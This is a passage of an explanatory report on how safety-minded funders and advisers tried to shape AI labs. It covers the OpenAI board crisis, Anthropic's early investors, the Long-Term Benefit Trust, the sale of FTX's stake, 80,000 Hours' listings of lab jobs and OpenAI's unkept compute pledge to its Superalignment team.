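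Others believe the seat was valuable and the safety community wasted it. One defender of the 2017 grant argued online that the grant lost its value only when the community lost its place on the board, and was surprised that people had made so little effort to keep that place. The directors' handling of the dismissal supports this complaint better than Karnofsky's departure in 2021, since he handed over to someone who shared many of his concerns. Sutskever testified that the dismissal process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The memo named people who might have confirmed its claims, but he did not speak to several of them and knew of no plan by the other directors to do so. Toner told Murgia that she had not anticipated the defections among senior staff. The directors then asked hundreds of employees to accept the loss of their chief executive, just before a share sale, with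 hardly any explanation.

Some board members' outside ties made it easier for Altman's supporters to dismiss their judgment, though these ties do not show that any of them voted in bad faith. Loeber noted that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, and that D'Angelo ran an AI chat service that partly competed with OpenAI.

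Better preparation might have changed the result. The directors could have questioned more executives, warned Microsoft and had evidence ready to publish. But each step would have made a leak more likely, and Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". Evidence might not have been enough either, since Murati had seen more of it than almost anyone and still called on the board to resign.

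The last possibility is that the seat worked until financial pressure overrode it. This is the most convincing of the three accounts of those five days in November. McCauley testified that OpenAI's non-profit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, and legally it did, since nobody overruled the directors or took away their powers. But the directors could not force 745 employees to stay, and Microsoft had offered those employees jobs. Toner concluded that self-governance cannot be relied on to withstand such pressures and that AI companies need outside oversight.

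Money was not the only motive, though. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his stake in OpenAI. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they failed to support Altman, and others were probably just loyal to him. Saying that the seat "worked" until 2023 also overstates what it achieved in the earlier years, given how little the directors were told.

By 2023 OpenAI's importance had attracted investors, and its staff held valuable shares. Both made it much harder for the board to act against the chief executive when doing so mattered most. Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant did not account for this effect of OpenAI's success.

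In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the non-profit that oversees it, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Foundation, he is a full director of the non-profit and sits on its safety committee, but attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

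## Who put the first money into Anthropic, and why?

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn led the Series A in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the Series B, announced in 2022. Both men worried about the risks of powerful AI, as did some of the other investors. Neither joined Anthropic's board.

### Tallinn's earlier stake in DeepMind

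In March 2009 Tallinn spent four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Until then Tallinn had doubted that AI threatened humanity's existence. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, which draws on an interview he gave in 2023, reports that he later became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, the London lab founded in 2010.

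He said in that interview that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A start-up sells a limited number of shares in each round, so if an investor who worries about safety buys them, an indifferent one cannot, and the founders have one fewer backer urging them to hurry. A board seat also lets the investor raise concerns in person. Tallinn eventually invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups.

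DeepMind also showed how the approach could fail. Google bought the lab in 2014 and became its sole owner, so whatever stake Tallinn held passed to one of the world's largest companies. An investor with a small stake can rarely prevent such a sale, and makes a profit when it happens.

Safety may not have been Tallinn's reason for buying into DeepMind. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says the investment first awakened his fears. Semafor's account, in which the fears came first, is more likely because it dates his talk with Yudkowsky to before DeepMind existed. The two accounts also differ over OpenAI. Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer, whereas Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and met Dario Amodei and others regularly, but never put money in.

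In 2018 and 2020, Tallinn gave Faculty, a London AI company, cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for research into making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. He already owned almost 9% of the company through his investment firm. He told Kahn that tools for understanding today's systems might also make it safer to use machines smarter than people. These gifts funded a particular research programme, whereas his later investment in Anthropic funded the company as a whole.

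### The Series A of May 2021

When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he contacted him immediately. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. The named investors were Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation since renamed Polaris Ventures. Anthropic did not publish how much each invested.

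Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes a company of 15 to 20 employees who worked over Zoom during the pandemic and later met for weekly lunches in a San Francisco park, bringing their own chairs. The company planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure other labs to follow, and publish what it learned except for the core technical details.

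The investors could see that they were paying for more than safety research. Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large systems that people could steer and understand. Amodei spoke of "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and of putting them to use. He told prospective investors that his team could build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the usual cost. But he also said that Anthropic expected to focus on research for the time being. Readers of the announcement would probably not have expected a company with thousands of staff.

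Tallinn told Semafor that he welcomed a lab focused on safety, but he also raised the main objection himself, saying that "on the other hand, this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. Hoffman had made the same complaint about OpenAI four years earlier. Tallinn does not seem to have had an answer, and he invested despite his doubts. By 2023 he was calling his strategy a failure.

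### The Series B of 2022

Anthropic's Series B raised $580 million, more than four times as much as its Series A. Anthropic listed Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors, but not Moskovitz or Schmidt. Ellison and Singh were senior figures in Bankman-Fried's businesses. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the announcement to 29 April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not released a product.

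Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million, or 86% of the total. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, dates the purchase to October 2021, five months after the Series A and well before the announcement.

Anthropic planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. Amodei said the company would examine how AI improves predictably as it grows and how new abilities and safety problems appear without warning. This is the community's old argument that safety researchers need the strongest models. It also supports building those models, and a funder who accepted it had no obvious point at which to stop.

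### Which investors were motivated by safety?

The evidence of motive is strongest for Tallinn. He had helped found two organisations that study threats to humanity's survival and had donated to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Kahn described this in November 2020, a month before Amodei left OpenAI, so Tallinn cannot have invented the motive later to make a profitable investment look noble.

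Moskovitz's motive has to be inferred from his giving. By 2021 his foundation had been funding AI safety work for about six years on Open Philanthropy's advice, and it had paid for the OpenAI grant, so concern about safety was likely a reason he bought Anthropic shares. The Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in both rounds, and its name is weak evidence of a similar purpose. McClave also invested in both rounds and gave no reasons in either announcement.

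Bankman-Fried's motives are less clear. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that he and Amodei moved in the same circles and shared concerns about powerful AI, and that mutual acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI. Amodei described him to Kantrowitz as an optimist about AI's progress who was interested in safety. But Bankman-Fried was betting on many companies at the time, illegally using his customers' money. Someone who expected AI to advance quickly also had a good financial reason to buy into a lab run by the man who had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model of the time. He could easily have had both motives, and nothing he did with the shares helps distinguish between them.

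Schmidt's reason for investing had little to do with safety. He knew Amodei socially, through the woman Amodei later married, and told Kantrowitz that an investor at such an early stage has "essentially no data" and must judge the people. He considered Amodei a brilliant scientist. Amodei promised to hire others and to keep the company very small, but Schmidt said he kept only the promise about hiring. "I figured it would be a very interesting research lab," Schmidt said. His investment is relevant to Tallinn's argument about displacing money from indifferent investors, because it shows that at least one rich investor without a declared safety motive was willing to buy in 2021. It is harder to say how much more such money was available.

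### How much of Anthropic did they own?

An investor's share of a company equals the money paid in divided by the value of the company once that money has arrived, known as the post-money valuation. Anthropic announced no valuation for either round, but FTX's purchase makes it possible to work one out. Kantrowitz reports that the $500 million bought 13.56% of the company:

$500 million ÷ 0.1356 ≈ $3.7 billion

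At that valuation, the full $580 million bought about 15.7%.

The number of shares gives a check on this. Huxiu reports that FTX held 44,539,240 shares. Notice.co, a data firm that works from corporate filings, lists a Series B price of $11.2261 a share in its *Anthropic Report* (2024). At that price, FTX's shares were worth almost exactly $500 million. If they made up 13.56% of Anthropic, the company had about 328 million shares in all.

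The same report lists a Series A price of $2.5656 per share, so $124 million bought roughly 48 million shares. The table compares the two purchases, assuming every share counted equally.

| | All Series A investors | FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | $124 million | $500 million |
| Price per share | $2.57 | $11.23 |
| Shares bought | about 48.3 million | 44.5 million |
| Part of Anthropic after the Series B | about 14.7% | 13.56% |

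Tallinn's group got a slightly larger stake than FTX for a quarter of the money, because the share price rose more than fourfold between the two purchases. The Series A stake and the whole of the Series B together come to about 30% of the company. Even if every early investor had cared only about safety and every share had carried a vote, they could not have outvoted the founders and staff, who held most of the rest.

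Their share also shrank whenever Anthropic sold stock to someone else. FTX kept all its shares until 2024, but by then they made up only 7.84% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). That implies about 568 million shares in total, some 240 million more than after the Series B. An early investor would have had to buy shares in every later round, at ever higher prices, to keep the same percentage of Anthropic.

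### What say did the investors get?

Tallinn did not take a board seat, but he wanted someone he trusted to have one. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board. The arrangement resembled the one at OpenAI, where Karnofsky had sat on the board, and it tied Anthropic to the same small group of people. The director meant to represent safety concerns worked for a grantmaker funded mainly by another Series A investor.

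Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had noticed enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried, the largest early investor, off the board and sell him nonvoting shares. If he is right, Bankman-Fried had no formal say in how Anthropic was run. Amodei said this after Bankman-Fried had gone to prison, when it was convenient to say he had been wary, but other accounts of the investment do not contradict him.

Non-voting shares also weaken the case for displacing investors who are indifferent to safety, because an investor's views matter less without a vote or a board seat. Those views could still matter informally, for instance when the company needs more money and wants to keep its backers happy. But the founders had found they could raise $500 million without giving up control, and they could offer the same terms to investors who cared only about profit. Anthropic later did so on a much larger scale. *Anthropic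 After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, in shares that carry no vote on general matters.

Commercial investors sometimes got a board seat. The venture capital firm Spark Capital gained one for its partner Yasmin Razavi when it led the $450 million Series C in May 2023, according to *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

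Neither of Anthropic's announcements mentioned a safety condition on the money, such as a right to delay a model or to block a later investor. Shareholders did have the protection of Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company risk a shareholder lawsuit if they sacrifice profit for a wider good. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and the mission in its founding document. Anthropic's 2021 document named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" as the aim of its work on AI, according to Willison (2026). Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

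This form protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to constrain the others, because it lets directors decide how to strike the balance. Shareholders elected the board, so someone still had to make sure that they chose directors who would put safety first.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic responded by letting people with no money at stake choose some of its directors. At the close of the Series C, it created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave them to a new Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has places for five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's rules are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The Class T shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and the number they could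 elect grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The trust was created more than a year after the Series B, so it was not part of the terms on which the early investors put in their money.

Critics asked whether shareholders could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the EA Forum, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had described the rules that allow this as "failsafe" provisions. They would help if the trustees behaved recklessly, but shareholders who disliked a cautious board could also use them.

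Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that shareholders could change the trust's powers in that document only if 75% of the board also agreed. The trust was to elect three of the five directors by May 2027 at the latest, or within eight months of the board's finding that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Its appointees could then block such a change. But Stein-Perlman thought most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably lay in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

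The March 2025 version of the certificate set out two ways for shareholders to override the trust. They needed either 85% of all voting shares, or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The Series A shares, from Tallinn's round, therefore carried some formal power. Holders of more than half of them could together block the second route, but they could block the first only if they had more than 15% of the total vote. They could use this power to defend the trust, but not to make it act.

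Another clause limited what the trust's directors could do. Some decisions, listed in an investors' agreement that is not public, could require the consent of either a director chosen by preferred shareholders or 61% of the board. Three of five directors make up only 60%, so the trust could hold a majority of the board and still be one vote short on those decisions.

In 2024 Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had not replaced two departed trustees, one of them Paul Christiano, and had not filled Muehlhauser's seat on the board. The trust's appointments to the board have included Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Anthropic said Narasimhan had experience bringing powerful technology to the public safely in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant, but neither man comes from the AI safety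 community in the way Muehlhauser did.

Zinner writes that after the listing in November 2026, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of the four needs additional approval. Existing trustees appoint new ones. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to choose the other three directors. No venture capital firm owns more than 5%, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the founders and the trust hold almost all the power.

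On paper this is a stronger check than the early investors had. It has not faced a test like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors used a clear legal power and lost anyway. A note under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this comparison and warned against assuming that real power in an AI company matches the documents. The trust's directors would face the same difficulty if they dismissed a popular chief executive, because Anthropic's staff also own valuable shares and could threaten to leave.

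### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Seven months after Anthropic announced its largest investment, bankruptcy administrators controlled the shares, and their job was to sell them for as much cash as possible.

Effective altruists worried about who would end up with FTX's shares in Anthropic. In an EA Forum thread, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one person suggested that the answer depended on company documents nobody outside had seen, and that the shares might carry no votes. They also expected FTX to struggle to recover anything close to its full $500 million investment.

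That forecast proved far too pessimistic, because the success of ChatGPT and large investments by Amazon and Google had raised the price of AI companies. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that Judge John Dorsey approved a sale in February 2024, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected. In March the administrators agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of the stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

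The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, which spent $500 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC has ties to Mubadala, an investment company linked to Abu Dhabi's government. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, paid about $100 million, and funds run by the asset manager Fidelity paid more than $44 million. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, also bought part of the stake. Grigera Naón says Jane Street paid $1.34 billion, but that is roughly what all the buyers paid in total.

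Few of these buyers had any known interest in AI safety. Anthropic kept the $500 million it had received in 2021, but Bankman-Fried's stake went largely to the kind of investors Tallinn had hoped to keep out. An investor displaces others only until it sells its shares, which a bankrupt investor has to do.

The administrators sold the remaining 15 million or so shares later in 2024. The two sales brought in about $1.336 billion, Huxiu reports, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

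## How did job boards and career advice send people to the labs?

80,000 Hours, the career advice organisation, has long advertised jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to readers who want to make AI safer. At first these included engineering and support jobs with little connection to safety. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, called on the organisation to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI's safety and security jobs on its board and has since put much blunter warnings beside them.

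### How the board works

The board lists more than three thousand new jobs a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. Staff find them by checking the vacancy pages of organisations they follow and by taking suggestions from experts and the public. 80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that staff normally spend less than a minute on a job if they already know the organisation and the type of role. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask outsiders. Staff already know the big labs, so they have probably spent less than a minute on most of the labs' jobs.

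A job can qualify for the board either by letting someone work directly on a problem that 80,000 Hours considers pressing or by building "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and credentials useful later. A job at a lab could therefore qualify even if the work did nothing for safety.

80,000 Hours also rates jobs, and visitors can choose to see the best-rated ones first. Two of the board's sorting options use this formula:

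score = 1000 × (rating + 1) ÷ dᵏ

Here d is the number of working days since the job appeared, and the exponent k is 1.8 in one option and 1.1 in the other. After ten working days, the first option divides a job's score by about 63 and the second by about 13, so a highly rated job stays near the top for much longer under the second. Under both options, 80,000 Hours' opinion of a job affects how many people see it.

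The organisation says a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation". It asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and no listing as neutral. It almost never recommends a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good. But it thinks a harmful organisation can have useful jobs, and that someone who takes one may improve the organisation or learn skills to use elsewhere.

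### What readers thought they were looking at

Many readers did not know that some jobs were on the board to build career capital. In September 2022 Yonatan Cale, who had always thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs, polled EA Twitter users. He told them that some of the jobs were there for career capital and that nobody could tell which, then asked whether they had known this and whether it mattered. Of 140 voters, 55% had not known and thought it important. The other three answers got about 15% each. If those answers covered the remaining combinations of knowing and caring, roughly 70% of voters had not known.

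The poll is weak evidence about the board's whole audience. People with a complaint were more likely to vote, and the wording encouraged concern. But EA Twitter users probably knew more about 80,000 Hours than someone who found the board through a search engine. At the time, a large heading on the board said that some jobs were mainly for career capital, and many regular readers had evidently missed it.

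Cale thought it might sometimes be right to take a harmful job to do more good, but wrong to send other people to one without telling them it was harmful. 80,000 Hours replied that it could not sort the jobs into two groups by benefit, because nearly every job offers some of both, but it promised clearer explanations and a visual mark for the organisations it recommended most. In September 2023 Cale added a note that the changes had mostly resolved his criticism. In August 2026 he added another, saying the board looked misleading again.

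### Remmelt Ellen's complaint

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about jobs that its job board had listed under AI safety. They included an IT engineer to look after OpenAI's Mac computers and office network, and a product manager to prototype services for Anthropic's customers. Ellen objected that the board didn't warn applicants about the labs' role in the race to build more powerful AI, and guessed that at least half of its audience knew little about that role. He asked for a one-line warning on each lab's listings, since people could click through to an application without reading any of the organisation's longer advice.

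80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job and left most of the others. Ellen made the complaint public in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton, who had written the organisation's advice on the subject, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He said this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

Hilton's *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, published by 80,000 Hours in June 2023, said that many roles could reduce the risks from AI, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage. In the August 2024 version, 80,000 Hours changed "many" to "some" and advised readers not to take a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture.

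The case for non-safety jobs depends partly on how little one person adds to a huge field. An anonymous expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes in the later version noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. The same person might learn enough to become a leader in safety research. The expert added that the argument does not apply to large labs or funders. It does not fit a job board very well either, since a board directs many people at once. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical work.

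It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually picks the candidate it expects to do the work best, and the labs' high pay and fast hiring suggest they are short of talent. By that reasoning, any engineers who joined the labs through the board's earlier listings probably sped up the labs' work slightly.

Ellen wanted effective altruist organisations to jointly stop recommending lab jobs, so that the whole community would see that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. Another participant answered that even safety staff with no power can watch what a lab does, talk to the people who build its models and blow the whistle if necessary. Ellen said that staff who did so would give him some hope, but asked when they would start. Within months, several OpenAI safety researchers had resigned and criticised the company in public. This supports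 the case for having such people inside labs, although these researchers gave their warnings as they left.

### The dispute of July 2024

Those resignations, OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its safety team, and its secret agreements to silence former staff set off a larger argument. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a public post on 3 July, Raemon (2024) argued that effective altruist organisations should no longer give OpenAI "free resources". He picked 80,000 Hours because its job board seemed to be the largest route for the movement's talent into OpenAI.

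Raemon accepted that some people might do good there. They would need to understand the company's culture, keep their own judgment under pressure from colleagues, and recognise when supposed safety research was mostly improving products. A public job board cannot select for any of this. He did not object to long articles that helped people think through the decision, though he disagreed with the one 80,000 Hours had published.

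He was less sure about security jobs, which protect a lab's models from theft. He admitted that the case for listing them was plausible but still wanted them removed, because he thought OpenAI had exploited the community and should find its own security staff. He thought a new safety team or an apology from Sam Altman would not restore OpenAI's standing, because OpenAI could easily provide either. He would reconsider if Altman left and, to a lesser degree, if other senior leaders admitted what had gone wrong and held Altman accountable. He thought 80,000 Hours should drop Anthropic too, but found that case less clear.

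Conor Barnes, who managed the board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put preventing human extinction first. He had already cut the board's OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, a small part of what the company advertised. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement of the organisation. He argued that even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking to competitors, so good people should do that work. He also thought it worthwhile to have talented people on the safety teams, even if those teams had little political power and came second to product development.

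Raemon then dropped the point about security and asked how Barnes could recognise a job that was safety work in name only. His example was an advertised job on OpenAI's Alignment Science team, and he estimated a 60% chance that it was really a job improving the company's models. Most of the listed duties, such as writing code and running machine learning experiments, would fit either kind of job.

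Barnes answered that he judged each job by its team. OpenAI said this team's purpose was to make AI follow human intentions even when it became too capable for people to supervise directly, and he doubted that this was a straightforward lie. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goals to give safety less weight. Raemon replied that OpenAI had already broken written promises about safety, and that a team could sincerely believe in its research and still be wrong about its value.

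Barnes was right about security, because protecting a dangerous model is useful whoever runs the company. His defence of the safety jobs was weaker. He relied on OpenAI's own descriptions just after saying he no longer trusted its priorities, and his tests would have identified an idle team more easily than a misguided one. A year is also a long time for applicants to wait for the results.

Another participant asked who would do excellent safety work at OpenAI but hear about the job only from 80,000 Hours, given that OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world. Barnes never really answered. By this reasoning, the listing was more likely to sway someone who already knew about the job and was hesitating, because the board's good reputation would make OpenAI look better. The argument is probably too strong, since people may know a company well and still miss a particular vacancy, especially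 at a lab that advertises hundreds. But it does suggest that a listing works partly as a recommendation, whatever the board intends.

### Warning labels and a two-part board

OpenAI's entry on the board described it as a "leading" research company that was "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work". Critics found this far too kind. One suggested saying that 80,000 Hours recommended particular jobs there but not necessarily others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted the entry to compare working at OpenAI with joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm it does. He argued that effective altruist organisations act as a kind of rating agency, and that a rating agency fails at its main task if it will not publish bad ratings. Barnes admitted that he had neglected the wording, and he changed it within days.

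Someone else proposed splitting the board into one list of jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another of any jobs that might do good, preferably under a different name and on a different website. The proposer expected casual visitors to assume that 80,000 Hours approved of the organisations it listed, but offered to reconsider if a survey showed that fewer than 10% made that assumption.

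Habryka was wary at first. He thought one honest list of the most useful jobs, with harsh comments where necessary, served readers better than a list that left out jobs because they were embarrassing. But he agreed that casual readers form impressions from a quick look, and said he liked the idea of different sections. Comments help only if people read them, and the 2022 poll suggests many would not. Separate sections would have been harder to overlook, and would have forced 80,000 Hours to say publicly which one Anthropic belonged in.

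### Is a listing an endorsement?

Judging a job separately from its employer makes sense for security work. It is harder to do for safety research, because its value depends on whether the company provides computing power, listens to the results and tells the truth about the role. Recommending a safety research job to strangers means trusting the employer on at least those points.

The board's presentation also blurs the distinction. Its front page, 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, describes the vacancies as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Elsewhere on the site, 80,000 Hours' *DeepMind* page is under the heading "Top-recommended organisations", though this may be an old label. A reader could reasonably conclude that 80,000 Hours approves of the labs.

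In a later exchange, Barnes said that the board's policy was not to post frontier lab jobs in which the work made AI more capable. That was a clear change from Hilton's position in February 2024. Barnes added that the board would never list a job it considered harmful in the hope that a conscientious person would do less damage than someone else would. He said it might list a job that the average recruit would do badly but the board's users would do well because they know more about effective altruism, although he could not think of an example. Cale had pointed out in 2022 that many users find the board through search engines and marketing, and they may not have the knowledge that Barnes assumed.

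A job board's listing endorses the job, and in practice it also gives the employer some credibility. How much depends on the text the board publishes with the listing, and that text has changed considerably since 2024.

### The boards in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours now limits all three labs to jobs in safety, policy and security, but it treats them differently in other ways.

| Lab | Date | Jobs listed | Advice to readers |
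|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 12 | Does not necessarily recommend other jobs there |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 30 | Recommends almost no jobs there; has concerns about its safety record |
| Anthropic | Late November 2026 | 38 | Take a safety job only with a confident case for its impact, checked with other people |

The advice on 80,000 Hours' *Google DeepMind* page is close to what a critic had suggested for OpenAI in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page is harsher, but the organization keeps safety and security jobs listed because it says OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade, which could make such work extremely important. It suggests that readers who receive an offer from OpenAI consider asking 80,000 Hours for advice.

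The harshest language is on 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page, though it is about frontier companies in general. These companies are racing towards AI that improves itself, 80,000 Hours writes, and "we think this is gambling with our future". The tone may differ because of the date more than the company, since the Anthropic text is the most recent of the three. The passage appears under the heading "Our Take On This Organisation", where 80,000 Hours now states its opinion of the employer openly and makes clear that the listing does not mean it approves of Anthropic's overall course.

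Policy jobs remain the most doubtful listings. Ellen had complained that some of them looked like lobbying. 80,000 Hours thinks that policy staff at AI companies often do useful work, but warns of a conflict of interest because the companies are helping to write their own rules. It has also heard of labs encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles instead. The board cannot prevent this, so someone who applies for a carefully chosen safety listing may still end up in a job unrelated to safety.

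Meanwhile, the board has focused more on AI. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the change to an "all-hands-on-deck situation" created by that year's AI progress. Experienced job seekers now see fewer non-AI jobs on the board, although many of its AI jobs are outside the labs.

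Other sites may list a job without the warnings. In 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised for someone to lead grantmaking on AI model safety at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, at $220,000 to $300,000 a year. The successful candidate would recommend grants for safety research and tests of AI models. The board tagged the job as "Direct high impact on an important cause". The job involves funding safety researchers rather than building models, but it also ties those researchers to OpenAI's parent organisation.

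The Effective Altruism board gave the same tag to a job at OpenAI researching the risks of self-improving AI. The board takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another career advice organisation. Someone who finds OpenAI there sees a promise of high impact, whereas 80,000 Hours would have started with its concerns about the company.

### How many people went to the labs?

80,000 Hours' headline figures do not measure how many people it sent to the labs. More than 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their career plans because of its work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Work with us*. That figure covers every cause and employer, and not everyone who changes plans takes a new job. 80,000 Hours also reports that, since it changed strategy in 2025, about 88% of its job board's users have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. These include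 jobs at charities, universities and government bodies, and many people who click never apply.

The 38 Anthropic jobs equal less than 1% of the company's workforce of more than 5,000, so filling them all through the board would hardly change its size. The three labs together had 80 jobs listed, equal to about 7% of the estimated 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025. The board could therefore considerably affect where safety specialists work while adding little to the labs' total staff. These comparisons are rough, because the counts cover only particular moments and the labs would have filled many of the jobs without help.

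Career advice also moves people out of the labs, and a count of those who joined would leave out what they did afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page for staff at frontier companies and others, urges lab employees to use their influence while they still have it. Its examples include Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI.

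## Why did the safety community lose confidence in OpenAI?

Much of the safety community lost confidence in OpenAI in May 2024. Within ten days, the leaders of its main long-term safety team resigned, and the public learned that departing staff had to promise silence or risk losing their shares. When Sam Altman was dismissed and returned six months earlier, outsiders could only guess what the directors knew, but in May they had documents and named witnesses. More former employees then came out against OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control of the company. OpenAI has since given way on some of these complaints. In November 2026 it proposed shared limits on AI and published data on its own models' progress, and even a researcher who had quit in protest thanked it for the data.

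### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a former DeepMind researcher. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of keeping superintelligence under human control, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Safety researchers at a lab compete with product teams for chips, so a reserved share mattered more to them than a statement of good intentions. One effective altruist wrote online that the commitment showed Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had been worthwhile. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira wanted the company to pause rather than set itself a four-year deadline.

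The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If a lab's computing power quadruples every year, 20% of its 2023 total is less than 0.1% of its 2027 total.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%. Instead, it received a much smaller allocation from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the last. According to OODA Loop, a team member said the company often refused requests for a fraction of the promised amount.

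Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and later press reports largely repeat their claims. But Leike complained under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", Wccftech reported. The vague terms give OpenAI a partial defence, since a team due to receive most of its computing power in the fourth year could not expect much in the first. But OpenAI could no longer use that defence once it dissolved the team after ten months.

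OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the shortfall. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original announcement had reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence. Company-wide safety efforts can also include work such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, so OpenAI could meet the new commitment without doing any research on aligning superintelligence.

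### The departures of May 2024

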